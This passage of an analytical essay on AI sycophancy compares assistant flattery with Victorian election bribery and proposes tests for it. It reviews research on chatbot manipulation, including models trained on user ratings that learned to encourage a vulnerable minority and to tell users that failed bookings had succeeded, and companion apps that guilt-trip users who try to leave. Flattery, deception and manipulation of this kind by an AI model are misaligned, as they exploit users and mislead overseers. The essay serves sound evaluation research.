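Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and those updates included the March version the company had just restored. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept that version because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. If so, the company tolerated some flattery for the sake of a more capable assistant, a purpose that is neither charity nor ambition. In August it released GPT-5, which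 was less validating. In October, Turley told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

The Windsor question suggests that the click reward was a cause of the flattery. On the Boston question, popularity was a minor motive, and the answer to the Salisbury question differs between April, August and October. I give the Salisbury question the most weight because companies, like candidates, can usually cite respectable motives, and we learn most from what they do when acting on those motives requires a sacrifice.

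Corrupt treating also requires the giver to know that it is wrong, and the sources differ on what OpenAI knew. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk for a while. Three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both could be true, since people can discuss a problem without recording it as a test result. On this evidence, the release looks careless rather than corrupt. OpenAI overrode a warning, but nothing published shows that it knew flattery, rather than better answers, was bringing people back.

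A repeat would be harder to excuse because in May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with model behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

### What the companies say they want

Providers' published policies are useful mainly as a standard to hold them to. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) said that it wanted models that are useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers. One of the three requirements it listed for this was to protect its "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm, so the company was fairly open about having interests of its own. It also promised not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy.

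That was the same month as the memo about daily users. The two are compatible if more people return because the assistant has become more useful, which is how OpenAI defends counting return visits. But OpenAI could meet the target just as easily with flattery.

OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. An assistant that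 hides the cost of postage from a hopeful biscuit seller is dishonest and leaves the seller less able to make an informed choice.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), quotes at length the passage most relevant to flattery. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", because such a model is least useful in the cases that users did not anticipate. The model should consider how the user might respond if they saw consequences they had overlooked or had more time to think. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might regret. But the model should not privately decide what somebody "really" wants. With the biscuit plan, the model would mention the postage and then leave the decision to the user.

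This is good advice, but its only objection to seeking approval is that doing so fails the user. It doesn't address the provider's gain. A model could follow the passage perfectly while managers still chose between versions by how many people came back.

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models as emphasising character and virtue. He thinks the Spec's 2026 rewrite widened the contrast. OpenAI removed sections on loving humanity and being curious, which it classed as style guidance, and he objects that loving humanity is not a style.

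He has a point about the purpose test, because love is a motive. A friend who tells you out of love that your plan won't work may use the same words as one who does so only because a rule requires it, but the two would act differently in cases the rule didn't cover. However, outsiders can check whether an assistant follows a rule about mentioning overlooked costs, while an assistant that only imitates good character might pass every check that one with good character would. Neither a document about the model's character nor one about its conduct settles what the company rewards in training or counts as success after a launch.

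### Varying what the provider stands to gain

Some users try to work out an assistant's purpose from its manner. Noshin and colleagues found Reddit users who interpreted closing offers such as "Would you like me to..." as an attempt to keep them talking. One user with health anxiety complained that such offers made their spiralling worse. But an offer to draft a letter to investors can be useful and also prolong the conversation, so a user can't tell from its wording whether the assistant made it to help them or to keep them talking.

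Election judges had a better method, which was to compare what the giver did when more or less was at stake. At Stafford, a sitting member gave £720 to charity through his agent at the Christmas before an election, after giving only £300 the year before. Mr Justice Blackburn said he was "not charitable enough" to draw any conclusion except that such gifts were meant to influence the election. At Plymouth, a member had for years sent between £250 and £500 at a time for the poor, often to mark occasions such as a child's wedding. He did the same in other places with which he was connected, and the court refused to infer a corrupt motive. (The judges added that a gift made to win votes is corrupt whether or not it succeeds, which tells against Mawrey's demand for a converted voter.)

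The comparison at Stafford has an obvious weakness, because the second winter may have been harder and the poor may have needed more. With an assistant we can hold the need fixed. I propose the following measure, where $A$ is the amount of accommodation:

$$D=A(\text{same need, high stake})-A(\text{same need, low stake})$$

If an assistant gives a draft 6 out of 10 normally, but gives the same draft 8 when the user is about to rate the service, then $D$ is 2. A single pair of marks could differ by chance, so a proper test might go like this:

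1. Collect 200 drafts of varying quality.
2. Ask the assistant to mark each draft twice, in separate conversations and with the same request.
3. In one conversation, have the user mention being about to rate the assistant. In the other, have the user mention being about to rate something of no interest to the provider, such as a restaurant.
4. Subtract the marks for each draft and average the differences.

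If the differences had a standard deviation of 3 points across drafts, the average would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points. An average difference of 2 points would then be unmistakable, but one of 0.2 could easily be noise.

The remark about the restaurant is included because any extra text can change a model's answers. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) compares models' answers with and without context from two weeks of real conversations by 38 people. Profiles that a model had stored about a user had the largest effect, raising agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the added context was synthetic. Unless both conversations contain a comparable remark, a researcher could mistake the effect of added text for a response to the stake.

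It would also help to test other stakes, such as when the user is about to cancel a subscription or choose between this assistant and a rival. As a check, the user could be about to rate a rival's assistant, where flattery would not benefit this provider. If the marks rose just as much in that case, the assistant would be responding to talk of ratings in general, perhaps because people in its training data are polite around customer surveys.

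Researchers can use the measure most directly to answer the Windsor question, since in the example the assistant would have given a mark of 6 anyway. They can't use it to answer the Boston question by saying that the provider's gain supplied a quarter of the 8, because the scale has no natural zero for flattery, and a bad draft might have deserved a 3. For the Salisbury question, they should use plans with a serious flaw, so that pleasing the user and helping the user require different answers. If the assistant mentioned the postage in 90% of ordinary conversations but only 60% of those before a rating, researchers could say how often the stake outweighed the user's need.

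Finding that $D$ is zero would not clear the provider. Almost any conversation might earn a thumbs-up during training on user ratings, so the model may learn to flatter everyone equally. It would then give the draft an 8 whether or not the user mentioned a rating, and $D$ would be zero even if the ratings had caused all the flattery. The member for Plymouth also gave evenly, but the court had reason to think his habit came from benevolence.

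To detect a habit of this kind, the provider would have to vary the stake in training. For example, it could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether user ratings count, then give both the same drafts without mentioning ratings. In the worked example above, the copies would flatter 62% and 27% of the time, a difference of 35 percentage points. An outside researcher can run the test on conversations, but running the training test on a commercial model requires access to its training process.

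The provider could also test its own decisions by having the people who choose between versions record their choice before a launch, based on the answers alone, and only then see the figures for ratings and return visits. If they kept switching to the more flattering version after seeing the figures, they would be choosing by the figures. OpenAI came close to running this test by accident in April 2025, when its tone team disliked version HH and the A/B test favoured it.

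A positive difference would still not prove that anyone intended it. Training can teach a model to respond to an upcoming rating without any engineer having thought of it, and a company that discovers this and fixes it has done nothing corrupt. But if the company finds that its assistant adds two marks whenever a rating is near, and ships it because the ratings are good, it knows what OpenAI may not have known in April 2025.

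## Proportionality: how much pleasing is too much

Anyone can see how much an assistant flatters people, though outsiders seldom see the memos and training runs that would explain why. The *proportionality test* measures how far an assistant's accommodation exceeds what the occasion warrants. Election judges similarly treated the size of a gift as evidence of a motive they couldn't observe.

### Amount and custom as evidence

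In the Coventry case, where one candidate had promised to pay another's expenses, Mr Justice Willes said that even a farthing or a peppercorn would be a bribe if the giver meant to buy influence with it. Yet large sums could be innocent. Blackburn took a harsh view of the Stafford member's £720 of Christmas charity, but he accepted that many people gave away as much or more for excellent reasons. He objected partly because the member's election agent had handed out the money without any check.

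The judges compared each gift with a baseline. At Stafford the baseline was the £300 the member had given a year earlier, and at Plymouth it was the member's similar gifts in other places. For the school feast that The Solicitors' Journal listed as lawful in 1886, it was the usual practice. A relationship between giver and recipient could also make a gift look ordinary. The Windsor landowner gave £100 of flood relief to tenants who paid him about £3,000 a year in rent, so he was returning roughly 3% of it.

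Modern bribery law uses amount in a similar way. The Ministry of Justice's *The Bribery Act 2010* (2011) is guidance for companies, and the government's *Bribery Act 2010 guidance* page, last updated in January 2025, still directs them to it. The ministry does not want to prohibit "reasonable and proportionate hospitality" meant to improve a company's image or establish cordial relations, so taking foreign clients to a rugby match at Twickenham is very unlikely to be an offence. More lavish hospitality for a foreign official generally supports a stronger inference that the company wants something in return.

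The ministry's examples show that need matters as well as cost. A company may fly an official to New York to meet its executives if that suits both sides. The same flight looks suspicious if the executives were in the official's own country the week before and could have met there. Likewise, an assistant may be right to call one business plan "excellent", but the same praise may need explaining for another.

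### Whether small gifts are harmless

The main objection to this test is that small gifts also sway people. The usual evidence comes from meals that drug companies buy for doctors. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) matched records of drug company payments with the prescriptions of 279,669 American doctors. Of the 63,524 payments connected with four brand-name drugs, 95% were meals, which cost less than $20 on average. Doctors who had received a single meal promoting a drug were more likely to prescribe it over its alternatives.

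| Drug and class | Average share of prescriptions in its class | Odds ratio with one meal | Share this would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin (statins) | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
| Nebivolol (beta-blockers) | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Olmesartan (ACE inhibitors and ARBs) | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| Desvenlafaxine (antidepressants) | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

The last column is a rough calculation that applies each odds ratio to the drug's average share. Doctors who received more meals, or meals costing over $20, prescribed the drugs at even higher rates.

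DeJong and colleagues claim only an association, not cause and effect. They adjusted for factors including each doctor's specialty and general preference for brand-name drugs, according to TCTMD's *When Industry Pays for Meals*, a news report on the study. But they counted meals from August to December 2013 and prescriptions from all of 2013, so many of the prescriptions came before the meals. Sales staff may also take lunch to doctors who already like the drug, a possibility that *Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia* raises about its own similar results. And the lunch usually comes with a sales talk, which might change a doctor's mind on its own.

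A later study, *Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin*, compared 102,590 matched doctors. Those who received payments related to the drug in 2016 had about 58 more claims for it in 2017 than those who did not. But their claims had grown by only 2.4 more than the other group's since 2016, so nearly all of the gap already existed that year. Payments in 2016 or earlier could have caused some of that existing gap, so neither 58 nor 2.4 is a reliable estimate of the payments' effect.

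The doctors' lunches therefore make it plausible that small gifts sway people, without proving it. The chatbot experiments in *Science* are better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned people to receive the agreeable replies. A gift's small size may suggest that the giver's motive is innocent, but it doesn't show that the recipient's judgement is unaffected. Cost is an especially poor guide to how much an assistant's praise sways users, since the praise costs almost nothing to produce.

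### Measuring excess

The alternative is to measure how far an assistant's response goes beyond what was deserved:

$$E=A_{\text{given}}-A_{\text{warranted}}$$

Suppose judges who don't know the author give an essay 5 out of 10, and the assistant tells the author it deserves 8. The excess is 3. If the assistant had said 4, the excess would be −1, and the assistant would have been too harsh.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, already use a definition of this kind. They add up the intensity of the praise in a reply, subtract the praise that the user's work warrants, and count any negative result as zero. That makes sense for deciding whether a particular reply is sycophantic, but it can mislead when averaged over many replies. If an assistant's marks were right on average but varied at random with a standard deviation of 1 point, it would appear to have an average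 excess of 0.4 points. Keeping the negative values would give the correct average of zero.

The harder problem is deciding what is warranted. Three baselines are available, and they can give different answers about the same essay:

| Baseline | Who marks the essay | Mark | Excess if the assistant tells the author 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Qualified judges who don't know the author | 5 | 3 |
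| Crowd | A large group of ordinary readers | 6 | 2 |
| The assistant itself | The same assistant, without knowing that the user wrote it | 7 | 1 |

Expert marks are the most convincing baseline where experts exist, though experts disagree. Vennemeyer and colleagues asked two schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years' experience, whether replies contained excessive praise. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the teachers' agreement was 0.58 with each other and averaged 0.45 with the researchers. An excess of half a point could easily come from the choice of judges, so a tester should average the marks of several judges.

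A crowd can judge a quarrel between flatmates, where there is no obvious expert. But a crowd has its own norms, and people on a blunt internet forum may be harsher than a sensible friend.

Using the assistant's own answer as the baseline also helps when an assistant overrates an essay because it is a poor judge of essays. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) uses this design to study reputation. Five models reviewed the same academic papers with either no named author or one of low, middling or high reputation. Four of the five rated papers higher when the stated author had a high reputation than when the author had a low one. This is deference to status rather than flattery of the user, but a tester could easily name the user as the author instead.

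Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026), in *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, used the same baseline for moral judgements. They had three versions of GPT-5.4 rate 25 ambiguous situations from −5 (not acceptable) to +5 (acceptable), then rate them again after the user had given a rating. Their measure is

$$\psi=|B-T|-|I-T|$$

where $B$ is the model's original rating, $T$ is the user's and $I$ is the model's new one. If the model first says +1, the user says −5 and the model then says −1, the distance between them has shrunk from 6 to 4, so $\psi$ is 2. The models moved most consistently towards users who disapproved. Strong approval had little effect or even pushed the ratings away, so a model that gives way to its users does not always become kinder. In the strongest versions, the user also claimed that there was a clear consensus, which a model could reasonably treat as evidence.

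The assistant's own answer can't reveal a habit of flattering everybody. For that reason it works best alongside expert marks. In the essay example, the total excess of 3 divides into two parts:

$$8-5=(8-7)+(7-5)$$

One point comes from knowing that the user wrote the essay. The other two come from general leniency or bad judgement. Telling these two causes apart would take more tests, such as checking whether the assistant also overrates work that nobody wants praised.

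### Kind words and false verdicts

ELEPHANT, the best-known benchmark for flattery in personal advice, uses the crowd baseline. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in company, and defined social sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much. They put 3,027 requests for advice to eight models of the time and compared the replies with human ones, using GPT-4o to judge both.

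| Behaviour | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Hedged or indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggesting only ways to cope, not ways to change the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the user's assumptions | 90% | 60% |

They also used Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 42% of these, ranging from 18 to 65%. Most developers have since replaced the models tested, but researchers still use the benchmark. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies it to successive stages of training and uses the same AI judge to score the human and model answers, so a judge that finds reassurance too readily would raise both sets of scores.

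The headline result, that the models protected face 47% more than humans did, is the average of the four gaps in the table. About two thirds of it comes from reassurance and indirect language, which concern how an answer is worded. The gaps in what the models advised were smaller, though still large.

Some of the extra reassurance was probably warranted. The human replies came from strangers on the internet, who are an odd standard for warmth, and one reply told a person in a troubled relationship to "End it". The researchers say they do not regard the human answers as the truth. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that ELEPHANT can count deserved sympathy as a failure. Their benchmark scores what an assistant concludes separately from how it responds to the user's feelings.

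They illustrate the difference with a team leader who is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline and suspects it was deliberate. An assistant may acknowledge the frustration, but it should not agree without evidence that the delay was deliberate, or call the complaint proof of exceptional leadership. Such praise would break their rule that praise and blame must match the available grounds, even if the assistant had correctly said that the motive was unproven.

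A kind tone can be proportionate even when a kind verdict is not, and the tone can vary with the person. Vennemeyer and colleagues allow more praise for a five-year-old who solves a simple sum than for an engineer who does, which is right for encouragement. But a flawed business plan will lose just as much money whether a beginner or an expert wrote it, so the verdict should be the same for both.

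Too much warmth can still hide the verdict. Another of Pulipaka and colleagues' rules requires that the user be able to find the conclusion. An assistant breaks this rule if it says a draft looks good and buries the serious objection among minor edits. But a provider that tries to remove all warmth may overcorrect. The eight models they tested tended to yield under sustained pressure, or to become cold when told to put accuracy first.

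### How much current assistants flatter

Recent tests show large differences between models and between subjects. By Vennemeyer and colleagues' measure, praise was excessive in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. On moral reasoning questions, the rate was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 41.9% for Claude, whose rate on chemistry questions was 0.3%. Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message raised Qwen3's overall rate from 20.4% to 37.7%. Someone who asks for an opinion of their own plan therefore runs both risks, because the question has no settled answer and invites a compliment.

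The order of the top two models is uncertain, because human annotators' judgments reversed it. They found excessive praise in 18.6% of Claude's replies and 17.0% of GPT-5.4's.

The fullest recent comparison of assistants' agreement with users on questions of fact is *Pander Score*, by Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026). They took 349 claims and wrote prompts from users who seemed to believe or doubt each one. AI judges then estimated how confident the user and the assistant each sounded. The score is the slope of the assistant's confidence on the user's, measured in log-odds and multiplied by 100, so a score of 20 means the assistant's confidence moves about a fifth as far as the user's.

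The table gives their results for August 2026. To make the scores easier to interpret, it also shows how confident each assistant would sound to a user who seemed 90% sure of a claim, assuming it would sound 50% confident to a neutral user.

| Model | Score in conversation | Confidence shown | Score on instructions | Confidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | 51% | +19 | 60% |
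| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | 53% | +17 | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | 54% | +18 | 60% |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | 58% | +34 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | 59% | +65 | 81% |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | 65% | +70 | 82% |

"Instructions" are requests to carry out a task that rests on the claim. For example, a doctor might ask for a report to justify discharging a patient whose symptoms supposedly show no serious risk. Botas and colleagues included only cases where the truth clearly mattered. All 18 models they tested deferred more when given instructions than in conversation. An assistant might therefore question the biscuit plan when the user asks about it, but not mention postage when asked to write to investors.

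The two AI judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, but one judge's instruction scores were 6 to 34 points higher than the other's. A score of zero doesn't mean that an assistant is accurate, because one that told everyone the same falsehood would also score zero.

Averages can hide the cases that matter most to users. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports tests on newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The researchers asked models the same questions repeatedly to find those on which their own answers were split. Across a panel of ten models, a user's fairly confident opinion shifted answers about 40 percentage points more on evenly split questions than on questions the models answered consistently. Claude Opus 5's answers did not shift on either kind. Since models answer most test questions consistently, the average understates the effect on a person who brings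 them one difficult decision.

Companies' own reports are harder to use for this purpose. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes its tests of the model, Anthropic reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. In a September 2026 card, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often went along with system prompts that asked it to make claims it knew were false. Businesses that build on a model usually write those prompts, so the model may be pleasing the business to the user's detriment.

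### When every assistant flatters

Comparing a new model with an older one is like comparing a gift with local custom, in that the standard can change. Suppose that experts grading blind give a typical essay a 5, and every assistant does the same. Each provider then makes its next model score the essay half a point above the current average. After six rounds, every assistant gives the essay an 8. No model was ever more than half a point above the average at its release, but the gap between the assistants' score and the experts' has grown from 0 to 3 points.

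Victorian judges were fairly tolerant of charitable giving by would-be candidates. In the Boston coal case, Grove remarked that people who hoped to stand for Parliament were generally "pretty liberal" to local charities, and that as far as he knew no one had ever lost a seat over it. In the Westbury case, a candidate had sent £10 to a chapel at almost the same time as he issued his election address. Willes had often noticed aspiring candidates donating to causes they would otherwise have ignored, but he thought this fell short of corruption.

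The Ministry of Justice is stricter, warning that following industry norms does not prove that a company paid no bribe, particularly if those norms are extravagant. Robert Steinbrook, an editor at the journal that published the study of doctors' lunches, questioned the custom itself. TCTMD quotes him asking why physicians should "either expect or accept" such gifts, even if they are legal.

The stricter view suits assistants better, because a provider helps to create the custom that it would cite in its defence. This influence also affects the choice of baseline. An assistant's own blind marks will drift as its training changes, and a crowd used to generous assistants may start to mark generously too. Developers could guard against this by keeping a fixed set of essays and plans, with expert marks from a known date, and testing every new model on it.

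Inflated praise can hide differences in quality even when everyone knows about the inflation. If all assistants added 3 points to scores out of 10, users could try subtracting them, but an essay that deserves 8 and one that deserves 10 would both get a 10. Something similar happens with GPT-5.4's praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted its replies by how much praise the user's work warranted. From the lowest tenth to the highest, warranted praise rose from 0.04 to 8.12 on their scale, while the praise given rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The model praised weak work too much and the best work too little, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't reveal how much praise each deserved.

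Assistants' scores for deference in conversation range from +1 to +28, so a company whose assistant is at the top of that range can't claim that flattery is standard in the industry or that competition forced it to flatter. The excuse is more plausible for instructions, where even the least deferential of the leading models scored +17. But when a doctor has misread the symptoms, the patient is in just as much danger even if every rival assistant would also have written the discharge report.

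## Targeting: who is pleased, and when

An assistant that flatters everyone equally may do so out of habit. Habit is a poor explanation if the assistant mostly flatters users who fall for it, or flatters users more just as they decide whether to cancel a subscription. The *targeting test* is whether unwarranted accommodation goes mainly to the users who are easiest to sway, or comes mainly at the moments when users are.

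### Shillings on polling day

During an election at Youghal, in Ireland, people handed out large sums in shillings and half-crowns to the poor in the streets, on polling day and just before it. One gave away £160 and another £130, but none of the money went to voters. The judge unseated the winner for other reasons, but suggested that these gifts were not bribes. A Victorian textbook advised treating his opinion "with great caution", and said it was hard to believe that anyone could do the same again and get away with it.

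The judge was considering who got the money, and a person without a vote had no vote to sell. But some of these people may have had brothers who could vote, and the law also covered gifts to one person that were meant to win another's vote. Need also doesn't explain why the money was given when it was, since the poor of Youghal were presumably just as hungry a month later.

In the Wigan case, Mr Justice Bowen accepted that the distress in the town was great and that many houses probably had neither fire nor bread. He still held that politicians should keep charity "in the background" at election times. He said other people should have relieved the poor, because the politicians had another duty that day and could not properly do both.

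### Need, susceptibility and decisions

An assistant's replies may vary with a user's need, the user's susceptibility, or a decision the user is about to make. Need is a good reason to give someone more, as when an assistant offers more comfort to a bereaved user than to one who wants a pasta recipe.

A person's susceptibility is how easily their judgments or actions change when someone pleases them. Suppose an assistant has stored in memory that one user gives a thumbs-up whenever it praises her, and it praises her essays more than equally good essays by other people. The extra praise is a response to her susceptibility, because nothing about the essays explains it.

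A decision can matter to the user, such as whether to resign from a job, or to the provider, such as whether the user cancels a subscription. Some help should come just before a decision. For example, a warning about postage is most useful the day before the biscuit seller signs a lease. But the quality of the plan doesn't depend on when the user's subscription expires.

A lonely user may both need company and be easy to flatter, so an assistant that treats lonely users differently could be responding to either. Looking at what it gives them more of helps to distinguish the two. Loneliness is a reason to show a user more warmth, but not to rate their business plan more highly.

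### How training can find a vulnerable minority

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) seems to have been the first paper to show that training on user feedback can teach a model to single out the few users who reward manipulation. The researchers started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They had it talk to simulated users, whose reactions came from another language model, and repeatedly trained it on the resulting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

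In one setting, users of a therapy chatbot said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Most rated the chatbot highly for sensible advice, but a minority, whom the researchers called "gameable", rated it highly for encouraging them. Background notes described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice. The result held when the notes did not say that the gameable users were gullible.

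It may seem odd that so few users could have this effect. Suppose that encouragement earns +1 from a gameable user and −1 from anyone else. A model that can't tell them apart would earn, on average,

$$0.02\times 1+0.98\times(-1)=-0.96$$

so training would soon stamp the encouragement out. A model that can tell them apart earns +1 from the gameable users and loses nothing with the rest. In the formula for preference training given earlier, each prompt has its own best answer, so the share of vulnerable users doesn't appear at all. In practice it only affects how many examples the model has to learn from.

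The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried were disappointing:

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. The model remained almost as harmful but did better on safety tests.
- They had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it backfired in a setting where the chatbot had learned to tell users that failed travel bookings had succeeded. The filter stopped the lie, and the chatbot learned to talk people out of the trip instead.
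- They ran public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, and it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Bowen had suspected the charitable politicians of Wigan of a similar self-deception. But a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what produced its answer.

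These users were simulated, and real users don't come with descriptions of their character. The paper notes that paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. An assistant that remembers its users, however, knows a good deal about them.

### Sad and lonely users

Later researchers have mostly tested whether models treat some users differently, without training the models on ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on replies rewritten in a warmer style. On questions of fact and medicine, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the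 model or deferred to it.

Admirers would be an obvious target for a flatterer, so the narrower gap for them suggests misplaced tact towards sad people rather than a search for users who are easy to exploit. The training also didn't use ratings, and the sensitivity to sadness came with the warm style.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing targeting in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*. They showed seven models 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. They first asked each model to assess the narrator's behaviour as a third party's, then sent the same post as if the user had written it. Of the posts where a model had found the narrator in the wrong, the share in which it withheld that judgement from the user ranged from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for Llama 3.3.

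The researchers then told the models how the user had been feeling lately. On average, models withheld their criticism more often by the following amounts:

| What the model was told about the user | Increase in withheld criticism (points) |
|---|---|
| Lonely | 12.9 |
| Distressed | 10.3 |
| Joyful | 7.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that feelings act as a "vulnerability signal". The figure for joy makes that doubtful, because joyful people are not especially vulnerable, yet joy produced more than half of the effect. The baseline prompt contained nothing about the user, so some of the increase may come from including any personal remark. Loneliness adds about 5 points beyond joy.

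Models that withheld criticism often avoided taking a position rather than agreeing with the user, particularly on controversial opinions from users in a bad mood. Claude withheld criticism 16 points more often when users said they were distressed, but changed little when the system prompt described them that way.

People also go easy on sad friends, and a model could have learned to do the same from human writing. *Don't Blame The Preferences* presents evidence that sycophancy arises mainly while a model learns from existing text and example answers, and that preference training plays a secondary role. If so, a provider may never have rewarded its model for going easy on lonely users, but it would still have to decide whether to let the model keep doing so.

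### What an assistant remembers

Many assistants now store facts about their users and add them to later conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this affects 14 models, using about 3,300 messages from invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. Another person's profile made little difference, so the cause was information about this user and not just extra text. Every model became more agreeable, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

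A model that agrees more with every user is too agreeable, but it isn't targeting anyone. A stronger sign of targeting is that models given no user profile agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages whose writers seemed open to it. People who dislike being contradicted need correction as much as anyone, but they are the most likely to give a poor rating for it. The messages in the two groups also differed, so the users' attitude may not explain the whole gap.

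The same experiments provide some evidence against targeting by moment. The user profile raised inappropriate agreement by almost the same amount when the stakes for the user were high (6.99 points) as when they were moderate (6.94 points).

Results from real users are similar but less uniform. Jain, Calacci and colleagues found that stored profiles raised agreement in personal advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. They had no significant effect on GPT 5.1, so memory doesn't always make an assistant more sycophantic. When two of the models explained political topics, their explanations moved closer to a participant's views only if the model had inferred those views correctly.

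After withdrawing its April 2025 update, OpenAI concluded that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

### When a user says goodbye

The end of a conversation is a decision that matters to the provider of a companion app, because many of these apps earn money from advertising or from extras that users buy as they chat. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what six of them do when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, 1,200 in total, and looked for attempts to hold the user back. (The abstract calls the farewells "real", although a model wrote the user's side of each conversation.)

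Such attempts appeared in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. None appeared on Flourish, the sixth app. The paper's overall figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the figure to 31.2%.

Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, and it sold no extras. That fits the idea that apps pressure users to stay in order to make money, but Flourish is only one app, and it differs from the others in more than its finances. PolyBuzz and Talkie host fictional characters, some of which may plead with the user because pleading suits the role.

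To test whether the appeals work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
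|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at something left unsaid | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claiming to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The hint brought nearly 16 times as many messages as the neutral farewell ("up to 14×" in the abstract). De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and that anger accounted for some of the extra messages after every manipulative reply. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. They also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the user repeated that they were leaving.

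The forceful and needy replies made people want to quit the app. The hint didn't, although it kept people longest, so a provider that relied on complaints to find manipulation would miss the most effective kind. But these ratings came from people who had read a single exchange, so they are weak evidence of how users feel after months of such replies.

Most of these replies are closer to pressure than to treating, because they use guilt rather than gifts. They resemble the money at Youghal in their timing, since a line such as "You're leaving already?" can only be used on someone who is about to go.

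Longer relationships may bring stronger appeals. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) reports on diaries and interviews from 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The sample is too small to show how common such behavior is.

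### Young and isolated users

Critics worry most often about teenagers and lonely people, many of whom use these products. In their paper on a three-week experiment with an agreeable chatbot, Ibrahim and colleagues cite figures showing that 12% of American teenagers and over 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support.

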